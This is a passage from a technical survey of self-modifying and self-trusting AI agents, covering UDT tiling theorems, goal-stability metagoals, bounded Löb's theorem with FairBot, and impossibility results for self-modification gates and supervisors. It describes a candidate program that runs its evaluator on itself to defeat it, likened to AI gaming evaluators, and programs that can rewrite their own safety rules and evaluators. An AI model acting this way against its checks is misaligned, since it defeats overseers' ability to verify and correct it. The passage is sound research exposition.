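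UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each action separately. The second theorem adds an assumption called *policy coordination* to policy fairness. Together they imply that a UDT 1.0 agent never ranks a rewrite above all of its ordinary actions. Policy coordination means that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action.

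Suppose the agent strictly prefers a rewrite at some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. By coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as the rewrite. But that action is an ordinary one, so the agent does not strictly prefer the rewrite, which contradicts the assumption.

Coordination fails in the button example because an agent that expects its other instance to press red judges green to be the worse action, even though pressing green twice is the better policy. The assumption excludes this case by stipulation. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and the theorem does not explain how the agent could have reached that belief.

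### Trust without knowing the later choice

The third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0, but the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. Five narrower assumptions replace policy fairness and policy coordination. One of them has "argmax" in its name, which means the option with the highest value.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not a rewrite |
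| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as its ordinary twin would be if the agent were going to give the new response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever response belongs to the best pair of actions" as from the best pair itself |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response that is best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
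| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but need not know which actions this leads to |

Let V(a) be the expected utility of doing a at the present observation, and V(a, b) the expected utility of doing a here and b at the other observation. Let m be a rewrite, m′ its ordinary twin and r the response that it installs. In the following chain, a can be any ordinary action and b any response:

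```
V(m) = V(m′, r)
     ≤ max over a of V(a, r)
     ≤ max over a and b of V(a, b)
     ≤ max over a of V(a, "the b in the best pair")
     = max over a of V(a, "the b that is best by itself")
     = max over a of V(a)
```

The first line is fine-grained fairness. The second holds because m′ is one of the ordinary actions, and the third because r is one of the possible responses. The words in quotation marks are descriptions the agent can reason about without knowing which response they pick out. Faith in joint argmax lets the agent replace the best response with such a description, and action coordination then lets it replace that description with another. The agent is already certain that it will choose the response that is best by itself, so it can drop this condition in the last line. The rewrite m is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

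This agent can trust a choice it has not yet worked out, unlike the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, which know how each modification would change their behavior. How much the theorem explains depends on whether its assumptions already include that trust. Demski's own standard is that a safety technique is only as good as its safety argument, which requires researchers to keep track of their assumptions (*Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors).

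Faith in joint argmax comes closest to assuming the conclusion. Suppose the dam program's beliefs give opening gate 1 at an alarm an expected utility of 80, and opening gate 2 an expected utility of 88. In the morning, the program is uncertain how its own comparison will turn out and assigns a 3/8 probability to choosing gate 1. Leaving the choice until the alarm then has an expected utility of only 85, so the program prefers to install the rule "open gate 2", which has an expected utility of 88.

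The assumption rules this out by requiring the program to expect at least 88 from its own later choice, so it must know how good the choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

Action coordination again excludes the button trap, but it rules out fewer agents in that example than the assumption it replaced. An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, assumed that information about one response never changes which other response is best. This fails for every agent in the button example, because the better button is whichever one the other instance presses. Action coordination fails only for agents that expect red with a probability of at least 2/3. An agent that starts out expecting green satisfies it, since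 green is best by itself and also belongs to the best pair.

Limited self-modification makes the conclusion much narrower, though it doesn't assume the conclusion. If the dam program replaced its planning routine, it might change its response to millions of sensor readings. The theorem applies only to a change in one response and doesn't allow one rewrite to lead to another, so it doesn't cover a choice between whole chains of successors. Demski and colleagues call these restrictions "obviously severe" and expect to relax them, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come.

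The remaining assumptions rule out accidents, because the agent is certain that it follows its decision rule and that a rewrite does exactly what it should. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (Demski, 2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that removes part of this certainty. In that paper, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation, and there is no separate class of self-modifying actions. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

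The third theorem also uses expected values of expected values, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's reflective probabilities could make this consistent, but no program can compute them.

### Agents that have not finished calculating

Demski and colleagues would use logical induction to model agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions an earlier, limited tiling result of this kind by Sam Eisenstat. An agent in that setting eventually trusts its own choices over any easily computed sequence of actions, but only for a fixed number of steps.

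Combining logical induction with UDT raises a problem because UDT depends on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's first prices are nearly arbitrary. An agent that honored every commitment it would have made on the first day would be following those prices. Demski and colleagues want the agent to behave as if it had updated on later calculations whenever that is to its advantage.

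They illustrate this with another version of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. Suppose that after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after these same practice flips. The agent should then estimate the probability of heads, h, from the practice flips. The expected value of paying is 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, so the agent should pay if h is less than 10/11.

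Suppose instead that Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying, over all the practice flips it might have seen. Agreeing to pay after one series of flips now also helps the agent after every other series, so it should pay even after a hundred heads in a row. Tails comes up half the time across all possible worlds, so the decision earns an average of $50 for every time it applies and costs at most $10.

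UDT thus recommends the same choice as ordinary updating when a decision has almost no effect on how well the agent does in other possible situations, or on how likely those situations are. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for the results of calculations. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent can change its beliefs by thinking, without seeing anything new.

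They respond by using the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible state of belief. But a sentence that describes the whole list is far longer than any sentence the market has priced so far. In unpublished work, Eisenstat added rules for the probabilities of such long sentences. These rules let researchers treat each day's change in prices as ordinary updating on an observation.

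The agent must also have sensible beliefs about what would follow from adopting a given response. Demski and colleagues suggest two further requirements. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances, even very long ones, to the same extent. The second idea is Martín Soto's. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work with unfinished calculations and lead to more realistic tiling theorems, "if still woefully unrealistic". They have not proved such a theorem.

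*Seeking Collaborators* adds that a complete solution might still reveal little about when humans can trust an AI, because it would probably apply to agents with precisely specified values. Demski has since turned to agents that do update. MATS describes a model of when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress by AI.

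### Goals that converge

In the theorems about UDT, the agent has no reason to change its goal. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects advanced systems to change their goals anyway, and looks for a way to make the changes die out. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) Goertzel doubts that making part of the program unchangeable would work, because the adaptable parts would often end up bypassing it.

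The system instead has a *metagoal*, a goal about its own goals, to which it devotes some of its effort. Let G(t) be its goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. For some fixed number c below 1, the metagoal is to modify itself so that, over each interval of length N,

> d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)).

If c is 1/2, each change in the goals must be less than half as large as the one before.

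Goertzel's argument relies on the *contraction mapping theorem*. Suppose a rule F maps a suitable space to itself and shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. Then F leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying F repeatedly from any starting point converges to this *fixed point*.

Suppose the dam program's goal is a balance between flood safety and electricity, and let x be the weight it gives to safety, from 0 to 100. At every rewrite the new weight is x/2 + 30. The fixed point is 60, because half of 60 plus 30 is 60, and each rewrite halves the distance to it:

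| Rewrites so far | Weight, starting from 100 | Weight, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 45 |
| 3 | 65 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 56.25 |
| 10 | about 60.04 | about 59.94 |

The goals of successive agents converge to the same limit whatever the first agent's goal was, because a contraction has a single fixed point. A program whose designers cared only about safety ends up with the same goal as one whose designers cared only about electricity. The chain keeps the first goal only if that goal is already the fixed point, and the theorem does not show that it is.

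The metagoal also differs from the theorem's condition. The metagoal compares successive changes within one system, whereas a contraction must bring any two systems closer together. Suppose the first rewrite always adds 10 to the weight, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. A program that starts at 50 approaches 70, and one that starts at 20 approaches 40. Each program's changes keep halving, but the two programs stay 30 points apart.

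In this case the metagoal preserves the original goal better than a contraction does. The total drift is at most the first change divided by 1 − c, which is 20 points here. If the first change were only 1 point, the goal could never move more than 2 points. This guarantee would be useful if the system always met the metagoal exactly.

Goertzel expects it to do so only on average, because the environment and the system's own thinking keep disturbing the goals. Suppose every rewrite halves the distance to 60 and then adds an error of up to 1 point. In the long run, the weight stays within about 2 points of 60 but may never stop moving. Goertzel compares this to a damped spring that random kicks keep in motion. A rare, very large disturbance could still push the goals far away.

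Goertzel calls the argument semi-formal and lists seven ways it could fail. For instance, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or have several stable sets of goals and jump between them. The measure d might also miss something important. If it measures only the weight on safety, the dam program could redefine "flood" without any apparent change in its goals.

In more flexible versions, the system may also change the metagoal, and even d, as long as those changes shrink in the same way. Goertzel also describes metagoals for *moderated goal evolution*, which let goals keep changing at a limited pace. In every version, the system has to keep following the metagoal while it rewrites itself. One of the seven failures is that later modifications work around the metagoal and weaken it. Goertzel therefore offers the metagoals to make goal stability more likely, and does not prove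 that a system would choose to keep them.

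## Löb's theorem for agents with limited proof length, from 2016

The agents that ran into the Löbian obstacle could search for proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop at some point. Critch (2016), then a researcher at MIRI, investigated whether the obstacle still affects such programs by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a limited number of symbols. Programs with such a limit show the same odd behavior as programs without one. Critch wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that "infinite computational resources are not to blame". A limit does change what a parent can prove about its successor, because PA can prove that short proofs are reliable if the parent's own limit is high enough to fit that proof.

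### What a length limit changes

Let □ₖφ be the sentence "φ has a proof with at most k symbols". For any particular k and φ, PA proves □ₖφ → φ. Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, and whether each one is a proof of φ can be checked in PA. If one of them is, PA proves φ, and otherwise PA refutes □ₖφ. The implication follows in both cases.

So Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the parent with the two registers from proving that a child with a limited budget will never "prove" that 3 times 5 is 12. But going through the list is impractical, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives more than 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100. The parent needs a shorter argument, ideally one that works for every budget at once, but Critch's theorem rules that out.

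Let φ(k) be a formula about the number k. In its simplest form, the theorem reads:

> Suppose PA proves "for every k above k₁, □ₖφ(k) → φ(k)". Then there is a number k₂ such that PA proves "φ(k) for every k above k₂", and each of these φ(k) has a proof with at most k symbols.

If φ(k) is "3 · 5 = 12" for every k, the conclusion is false. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in general that children with limited budgets avoid this mistake. Critch's full version also allows the budget to be any other function f(k) that grows fast enough.

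### Counting the symbols

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, list the four assumptions Critch made about the proof system. The system can express every computable function, write a number k with about as many symbols as k has binary digits (40 for a trillion), and abbreviate long formulas. It can also check its own proofs: if φ has a proof with n symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most a fixed multiple of n symbols.

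The argument follows the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, but each step now uses some of the limited proof length. Let E(n) be the number of symbols the system needs to check a proof of length n. The argument also uses a second, smaller length limit m that grows with k, such as the square root of k.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) for which PA proves, for every k, L(k) ↔ (□ₘL(k) → φ(k)). One proof covers every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few symbols for each digit of k.
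2. Suppose L(k) has a proof with at most m symbols. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of □ₘL(k) → φ(k) that is only slightly longer.
3. PA can check the proof of L(k), so □ₘL(k) has a proof with E(m) symbols.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give a proof of φ(k) with about m + E(m) symbols.
5. If k is large enough, that is less than k. So □ₖφ(k) holds, and by the theorem's assumption φ(k) holds too.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that □ₘL(k) implies φ(k), which is what L(k) states. PA can carry out this reasoning for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
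7. For a particular k, L(k) therefore has a proof with N symbols plus a few for each digit of k. If k is large enough, that is less than m, so □ₘL(k) holds. PA can prove this for all large k too.
8. φ(k) follows from steps 6 and 7.

The smaller budget m must be large enough for step 7 and small enough for step 5. To use invented numbers, suppose N is 100,000 and PA needs 1,000 symbols to check each symbol of a proof. If k is 10¹² and m is 10⁶, the proof in step 7 has little more than 100,000 symbols, well below m, and the proof in step 4 has about 10⁹, well below k. The argument would fail with a budget of 50,000 symbols because the proof in step 6 alone would be too long.

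### Two programs that cooperate

The best-known use of the theorem is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players who choose independently both defect.

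Programs that can read each other's code can do better. The simplest way is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself, but then a single extra blank line in the opponent's code ends the cooperation. A program called FairBot looks at what its opponent will do instead:

```
FairBot(k), facing an opponent:
    search all proofs with at most k symbols
    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot(k)":
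        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

When k is large, FairBot(k) cooperates with its own copy, although each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other and one might expect both to defect. Let φ(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". If φ(k) has a proof with at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ(k) true. This follows from FairBot's code, so PA proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for every k. By the bounded theorem, whenever k is large, φ(k) has a proof short enough for both programs to find, so both cooperate.

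If PA's theorems are true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. It can also cooperate with opponents that aren't identical to it. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), the published version of the 2016 paper, includes a general theorem about robust cooperation of this kind.

The parent with the registers can't use Löb's theorem in this way. For FairBot, the implication □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) is true because finding the proof causes the program to cooperate, but a child's proof that 3 times 5 is 12 would not change the product.

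Self-fulfilling proofs can also do harm. Suppose the dam program refuses to install a new version if it finds a proof of "if I install it, the water will rise above the line", and otherwise installs it. If it finds such a proof, it won't install the new version, so the "if" part is false and the sentence is true. By the bounded theorem, the sentence has a short proof once the budget is large enough. The dam program then refuses the new version, however good it is. Duclaux and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects against everyone, including a program that always cooperates. Earlier work had given the opposite answer for that case.

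The dam program avoids this trap if it installs a version only after proving "if I install it, the water will stay below the line", because installing the version doesn't make that sentence true. Between programs, it is also risky to cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent will defect. CupodBot follows this rule, using FairBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to solve the open problem of what happens when the two programs meet. The programs' proof system treats the two actions alike, so exchanging the words in any proof gives another proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

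### A gap, a repair and a computer-checked proof

The threshold k₂ is an ordinary number because it comes from the lengths of actual proofs, such as N in step 6. This answers an objection that Stevens (2016) raised in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb’s Theorem*, that k₂ might be one of the infinitely large nonstandard numbers that PA can't rule out, in which case no real FairBot would have a large enough budget. However, k₂ could still be far too large for any computer.

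A different problem emerged in July 2026 when, according to Levine, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking a list of open problems. Sol proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. Levine calls the required condition "internal domination". The term fits step 5, where the budget must exceed the length of a proof for all large k. The argument uses this fact inside PA, so PA must be able to prove it.

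An example shows why PA must be able to prove that the budget grows fast enough, even when it does. Let φ(k) be "no number below k codes a contradiction in PA". Let the budget f(k) be k if φ(k) is true, and 0 if it is false. If PA is consistent, the budget is always k, which grows fast enough. PA can also prove that if φ(k) has a proof within the budget, then φ(k) is true, because if φ(k) were false the budget would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. Without this requirement, the theorem would then imply that PA proves φ(k) for all large k, and hence its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. FairBot's budget is k, and PA can easily prove that k grows fast enough.

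Researchers have since checked the theorem by computer in two papers. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which Duclaux and four co-authors presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, uses the proof assistant Lean 4 to analyze nine programs. It contains 45 theorems about how the programs interact, and an automated system found its own proofs of 40 of them. Levine reports that this work proves a version of Critch's theorem in a specially designed proof system.

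The paper with the symmetry argument followed in November 2026, with a sixth author. Its proof system is PA with names for the two actions, and it measures proofs by their number of symbols. It also replaces Critch's assumption that proofs are easy to check with a theorem. If φ has a proof with n symbols, PA can prove that fact in a number of symbols bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. Proving this theorem took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean code. AI agents wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every proof.

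A polynomial is enough because the smaller budget m can be tiny compared with k. Suppose m is the square of the number of binary digits in k, and checking takes exactly m¹⁶ symbols, which is the number of digits to the power of 32. With these invented figures, k exceeds the number of symbols only when it has more than 256 binary digits, or is larger than about 10⁷⁷. No computer could search that far. The polynomial is only an upper bound, though, and FairBots may cooperate with much smaller budgets.

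Levine's open problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. In the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, the ninth step, where PA checks its own proof of L, adds the most length. The bound of degree 16 therefore implies that the answer is at most some polynomial in k and the length of P. Levine wants the smallest possible bound, or at least a polynomial with explicit constants, and also the proof-length limit above which two FairBots cooperate. Levine suggests starting by running the search in a weak proof system and recording the smallest limit that works. The November paper proves that the limit exists but doesn't calculate it, and nobody appears to have published a solution by early December 2026.

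### A successor with the same budget

Suppose the child with the registers can search proofs with at most k symbols. PA has a short proof that 3 times 5 is not 12. If the child found a proof that 3 times 5 is 12, combining the two would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than the child's. The parent can rule this out by proving Con(n), the sentence "no proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", for an n slightly larger than k. How much work the parent must do to trust the child depends on the length of its proof of Con(n).

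A program that Duclaux and colleagues call AntiBot shows that an observer sometimes needs longer proofs than the agent it is predicting. AntiBot cooperates if it finds a proof, with at most k symbols, that it will defect, and otherwise it defects. Any such proof would have a false conclusion, because finding it would make AntiBot cooperate. So if PA's theorems are true, AntiBot finds none and defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof with at most k symbols, so an observer with the same limit can't prove what AntiBot will do.

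This gives a lower bound on the length of a proof of Con(n). If "AntiBot defects" had a proof with k symbols, PA could check it and reach a contradiction in about k + E(k) symbols. Con(k + E(k)) therefore implies that AntiBot defects, so a proof of Con(k + E(k)) can't be much shorter than k. If checking takes 9 symbols for each symbol checked, a proof of Con(n) needs at least about n/10 symbols. If checking takes the 16th power of the number of symbols checked, the bound is only about the 16th root of n. Duclaux and colleagues credit the general result, that the proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above 0, to Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986.

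Pudlák also proved an upper bound: in theories such as PA, Con(n) has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in n, far shorter than a list of all possible proofs. By Tarski's theorem, PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences with at most n symbols. It can then show, line by line, that a proof with at most n symbols contains only true sentences. The definition gets longer as n grows, so no single proof covers every n, in keeping with Critch's theorem. For a particular n, the argument shows the parent that anything the child proves within its budget is true, which is stronger than consistency.

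It is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough to prove Con(n), and this affects some encounters between programs. One of the programs in the November paper cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. When it meets FairBot, the search fails, so it cooperates. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own budget k, that a search with budget k fails. Otherwise it defects. Questions of this kind leave 9 of the 78 pairings among the paper's twelve programs undecided.

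For a chain of successors, the price determines how the budgets change. Suppose the first parent can afford a proof with 10¹² symbols. The prices in this table are invented:

| Price of trusting a child with budget n | Budgets of the successors | Length of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10n | 10¹¹, 10¹⁰, 10⁹ and so on | Twelve generations, down to a budget of 1 |
| n² | 10⁶, 1,000, 31, 5, 2 | Five generations |
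| n/2 | 2 · 10¹², 4 · 10¹², 8 · 10¹² and so on | No end |

A chain is useful for fewer generations than the table suggests. Suppose the dam program needs a million symbols to prove anything worthwhile about the river. If approving a child with a budget of n symbols takes 10n symbols, the chain has six useful successors, and if it takes n², the chain has one. As in the finite hierarchy of theories, each generation can prove less than the one before, but here the reason is a smaller budget rather than fewer axioms. A successor on a faster computer should be able to search longer proofs than its parent, but the parent can approve such a search in this way only if approval takes fewer symbols than the child's budget.

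## Why no program can check every self-modification

In the chains described so far, each parent judges its own successor. Designers could instead give that job to a separate program, a *gate*, which reads the current program and a proposed replacement and must eventually answer yes or no. Developers of AI agents already use gates such as test suites and automated code reviewers. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

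### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

Moser and colleagues use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. One program is an improvement on another if it has a higher score. Suppose the current program, p, outputs 0, and somebody proposes this replacement:

```
q(0):
    run the gate on p and the text of q
    if the gate accepts q:  output 0
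    if the gate rejects q:  output 1
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets q obtain its own text and run the gate on it. The gate always stops, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, and the gate has accepted a program no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, and the gate has rejected an improvement.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. A new version of the dam program could run the gate on itself, follow the operating manual if the gate rejects it, and let the reservoir overflow if the gate accepts it. Moser and colleagues see q as a formal counterpart of AI systems that learn to satisfy their evaluators instead of improving.

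A sound gate has to reject q, so it misses an improvement. But this loss doesn't matter, because q only outputs 1 when it is rejected, and the gate could accept a one-line program that does the same. The theorem shows that every sound gate rejects some good program texts, but not that the gate must rule out any useful behavior.

### Searching for an improvement

Searching a list for one improvement is less demanding than judging every candidate, but Moser and colleagues prove in their second theorem that no program can do it for every list. Such a program, called a *searcher*, receives the code of a program that generates a list of proposals. It must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that there is none.

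The proof uses a list that starts with a program q and then repeats p forever. This time, q runs the searcher on that list and outputs 0 if the searcher chooses q, and 1 otherwise.

| The searcher returns | q outputs | The searcher's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | It chose a program no better than p |
| p | 1 | It chose p, which is no improvement on itself |
| "no improvement" | 1 | It missed q |

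A perfect searcher is impossible because it could also serve as a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out. To find out whether a program r improves on p, you could give the searcher a list that repeats r forever. It would return r if r is an improvement and report "no improvement" if it isn't. Searching is therefore no easier than judging, although Moser and colleagues present the result as going beyond Rice's theorem, which isn't about searching.

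Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also shows explicitly how to construct, for any given gate, a program that defeats it, and their definitions make it possible to state exactly what a gate guarantees. They checked both theorems, and a third about checks with a time limit, in the proof assistant Lean 4. The Lean proofs do not cover their results about random gates or gates that require proofs.

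### Random, hidden and changing gates

Even a gate that tosses coins, so that q can't predict its verdict, cannot always stop and give the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least 2/3. If it could, an ordinary program could run it on every possible series of coin tosses and adopt the more common verdict, which would always be right. For a gate that tosses ten coins, this would take 1,024 runs. The ordinary program would then be a perfect gate, which cannot exist.

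Keeping the gate's code secret prevents an attacker from writing q, but q still exists, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because an attacker can learn to predict the gate by watching which proposals it accepts. A gate that remembers earlier proposals may change its verdicts, but in each state it is equivalent to some fixed gate, which some candidate defeats. A committee of programs has the same limit, because a single program can simulate all its members.

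The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues recommend basing some decisions on judgments from outside the automated loop. This may be good advice, but the theorems are not evidence that people can judge every program correctly.

### Gates that demand a proof

Designers can also give up completeness and keep soundness. A *proof-based gate* accepts a candidate program only after verifying, line by line, a proof that it is an improvement. The Gödel machine works this way. If the axioms are true, such a gate accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many of them.

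A program can list every pair of programs for which such a proof exists by generating all possible proofs. Suppose this list contained every case in which one program is an improvement on another, and take any program P. If P never outputs 1, the program "output 1" is an improvement on P, and this pair would eventually be listed. If P does output 1, you would find out by running it. By running P while generating the list, you could decide for every P whether it outputs 1, which is impossible. So the list is incomplete, and it must lack infinitely many pairs, because a programmer could add any finite number by hand.

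In this example, the hard part is proving that the *old* program fails. To prove that the new one outputs 1, you only have to run it. With a goal that covers all future time, it can be hard to prove that the new program succeeds. Consider this version of the dam program, where P is again any program:

```
W(hour k):
    run P for k steps
    if P has stopped:  keep the floodgates shut
    otherwise:         follow the operating manual
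```

If the manual is provably safe and keeping the floodgates shut eventually makes the reservoir overflow, then W is safe forever exactly when P never stops. If every safe W could be proved safe, you could decide whether any given P stops by running P while searching for a proof that W is safe. No method can decide this for every P, so some versions are safe but have no proof of safety.

Nobody needs these versions, since the manual alone does the same thing. Other losses could matter more, such as the Goodstein routine, which an agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic can't approve. Moser and colleagues' argument doesn't establish how often a proof-based gate would reject a valuable modification.

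*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares such gates with *classifiers*, which accept or reject a change based on a few measured features. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if the proposal is harmful, and let TPRₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that the total risk stays limited, and the TPRₙ to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

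When safe and harmful changes can have the same features, making a classifier stricter also makes it reject more safe changes. Let TPRₙ be the share of safe changes it accepts at step n, and δₙ the share of harmful ones. Under Scrivens's assumptions, TPRₙ is at most C · δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is below 1. If δₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4, this bound falls like 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, so the classifier accepts only a finite number of improvements on average. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, this argument can fail. In one example, a classifier that accepts one harmful change in a million accepts only about 87 safe changes in a million, while a gate that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts 500,000.

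Scrivens's simplest proof-based gate accepts only small changes. Suppose the water never comes within 2 meters of the line, and the designers have proved that changing the program's settings by one unit raises the water by at most half a meter. Any change smaller than 4 units is then safe. Scrivens tested this method on GPT-2, a small language model, where the gate accepted 35% of the safe changes. The gate's soundness in that test depended on an estimate, not a proof, of how much a change in settings can alter the model's behavior. The comparison also favors proof-based gates because they can use all of a program's settings, while the classifiers use only features that don't fully separate safe changes from harmful ones.

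### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

Rice's theorem also applies to the rewriting process. Suppose a fixed rule turns every program into its next version, and what the next version does depends only on what the current one does. Say that a rewrite *preserves the status* of a property if both versions have the property or both lack it. Whether a rewrite does so depends only on what the current program does. So if some rewrites preserve the status and others don't, no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether its rewrite does.

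Even when the original question is undecidable, a checker can sometimes tell whether a program *already certified as safe* will still be safe after its next rewrite. Take the property "gives an answer for every input", and a rule that deletes every answer except the one for the input 0. Every program with this property loses it at the next rewrite, so a checker that always predicts the loss is right about every certified program. The original question is undecidable here only because no checker can decide which programs have the property before the rewrite.

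For other rules, the conclusion is correct. Suppose the dam program's code includes the text of the program that will replace it next year. The designers may have certified everything the dam program does this year. But if its successor can be any program, a checker that could always tell whether the successor is safe would have to decide whether every possible program is safe.

No program can check every self-modification, but that does not force designers to choose between generality and lasting certification. A system can have a permanent certificate even if its behavior keeps changing. For example, a dam program could improve its forecasts every night, forever, but send each command through a short routine that blocks anything that would raise the water above the line. If no rewrite can alter or bypass the routine, a single proof about it covers every version. A program that never rewrites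 itself can also be general, because it can store what it learns in memory and act on it.

### Supervisors that need supervisors

A related argument applies to using one AI to supervise another. If the supervisor is less capable, the first AI may misbehave in ways the supervisor can't detect. If the supervisor is just as general and also rewrites itself, it needs its own supervisor, which needs another, and nobody has certified the last one in any such chain.

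This is a problem for a chain of self-modifying AIs that rely on their own judgment. But a supervisor can be far simpler than the system it checks if that system has to supply a proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that a powerful AI find the proof and a human-written program of perhaps a few hundred lines check it. People would have to understand the checker and the safety specification, but not the AI or its proof. The chain of supervisors can end with the checker because it doesn't rewrite itself.

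A weaker supervisor can cover infinitely many cases by checking a proof about the code, such as a proof that a program doubles every number. The argument against weaker supervisors rests on the limits of testing, in which a supervisor sees only a limited number of outputs and could miss misbehavior in all the other cases.

People still have to trust that the axioms are true, that the computer runs the checker correctly, and that the specification expresses what they want. A safe water level is easy to specify, but it is much harder to specify everything a general AI should avoid.

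### A program that can rewrite all of itself

A program that can modify itself might overwrite a goal its designers wrote into it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, study programs that contain a description of themselves. Such a program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs its next version. According to their completeness theorem, the program can reach any program text in a finite number of rewrites, and every version before the last can still rewrite itself.

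The program can even replace the code that does the rewriting. It stores the new code as data, transfers control to it and then overwrites the old code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no safety rule inside the program is certain to survive, because the program can rewrite both the rule and the evaluator that enforces it. They argue that a guarantee requires a boundary the program can't alter, and that human and institutional oversight is the only such boundary at present.

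The proof supports a weaker theorem because it assumes an evaluator that accepts everything and a rewriting routine that tries every possible text until it produces the desired one. A program with other routines may never reach that text. For example, a program whose rewriting routine always returns it unchanged never changes. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, each version's evaluator and rewriting routine determine the next version, so a given program follows only one path. They remark that the evaluator limits which path the program takes but not what it could reach "in principle".

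The theorem therefore shows that suitable code could overwrite any part of the program, including its goal, but not that a particular agent would ever run such code. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents can also change their utility functions, but gain nothing by adopting a worse one.

An outside boundary would still be useful in case the agent's rule for accepting rewrites has a flaw. But locking the text of the goal isn't enough, because a new planning routine could ignore that text. Goertzel had a similar worry about making part of a program unchangeable.

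### From all programs to one program

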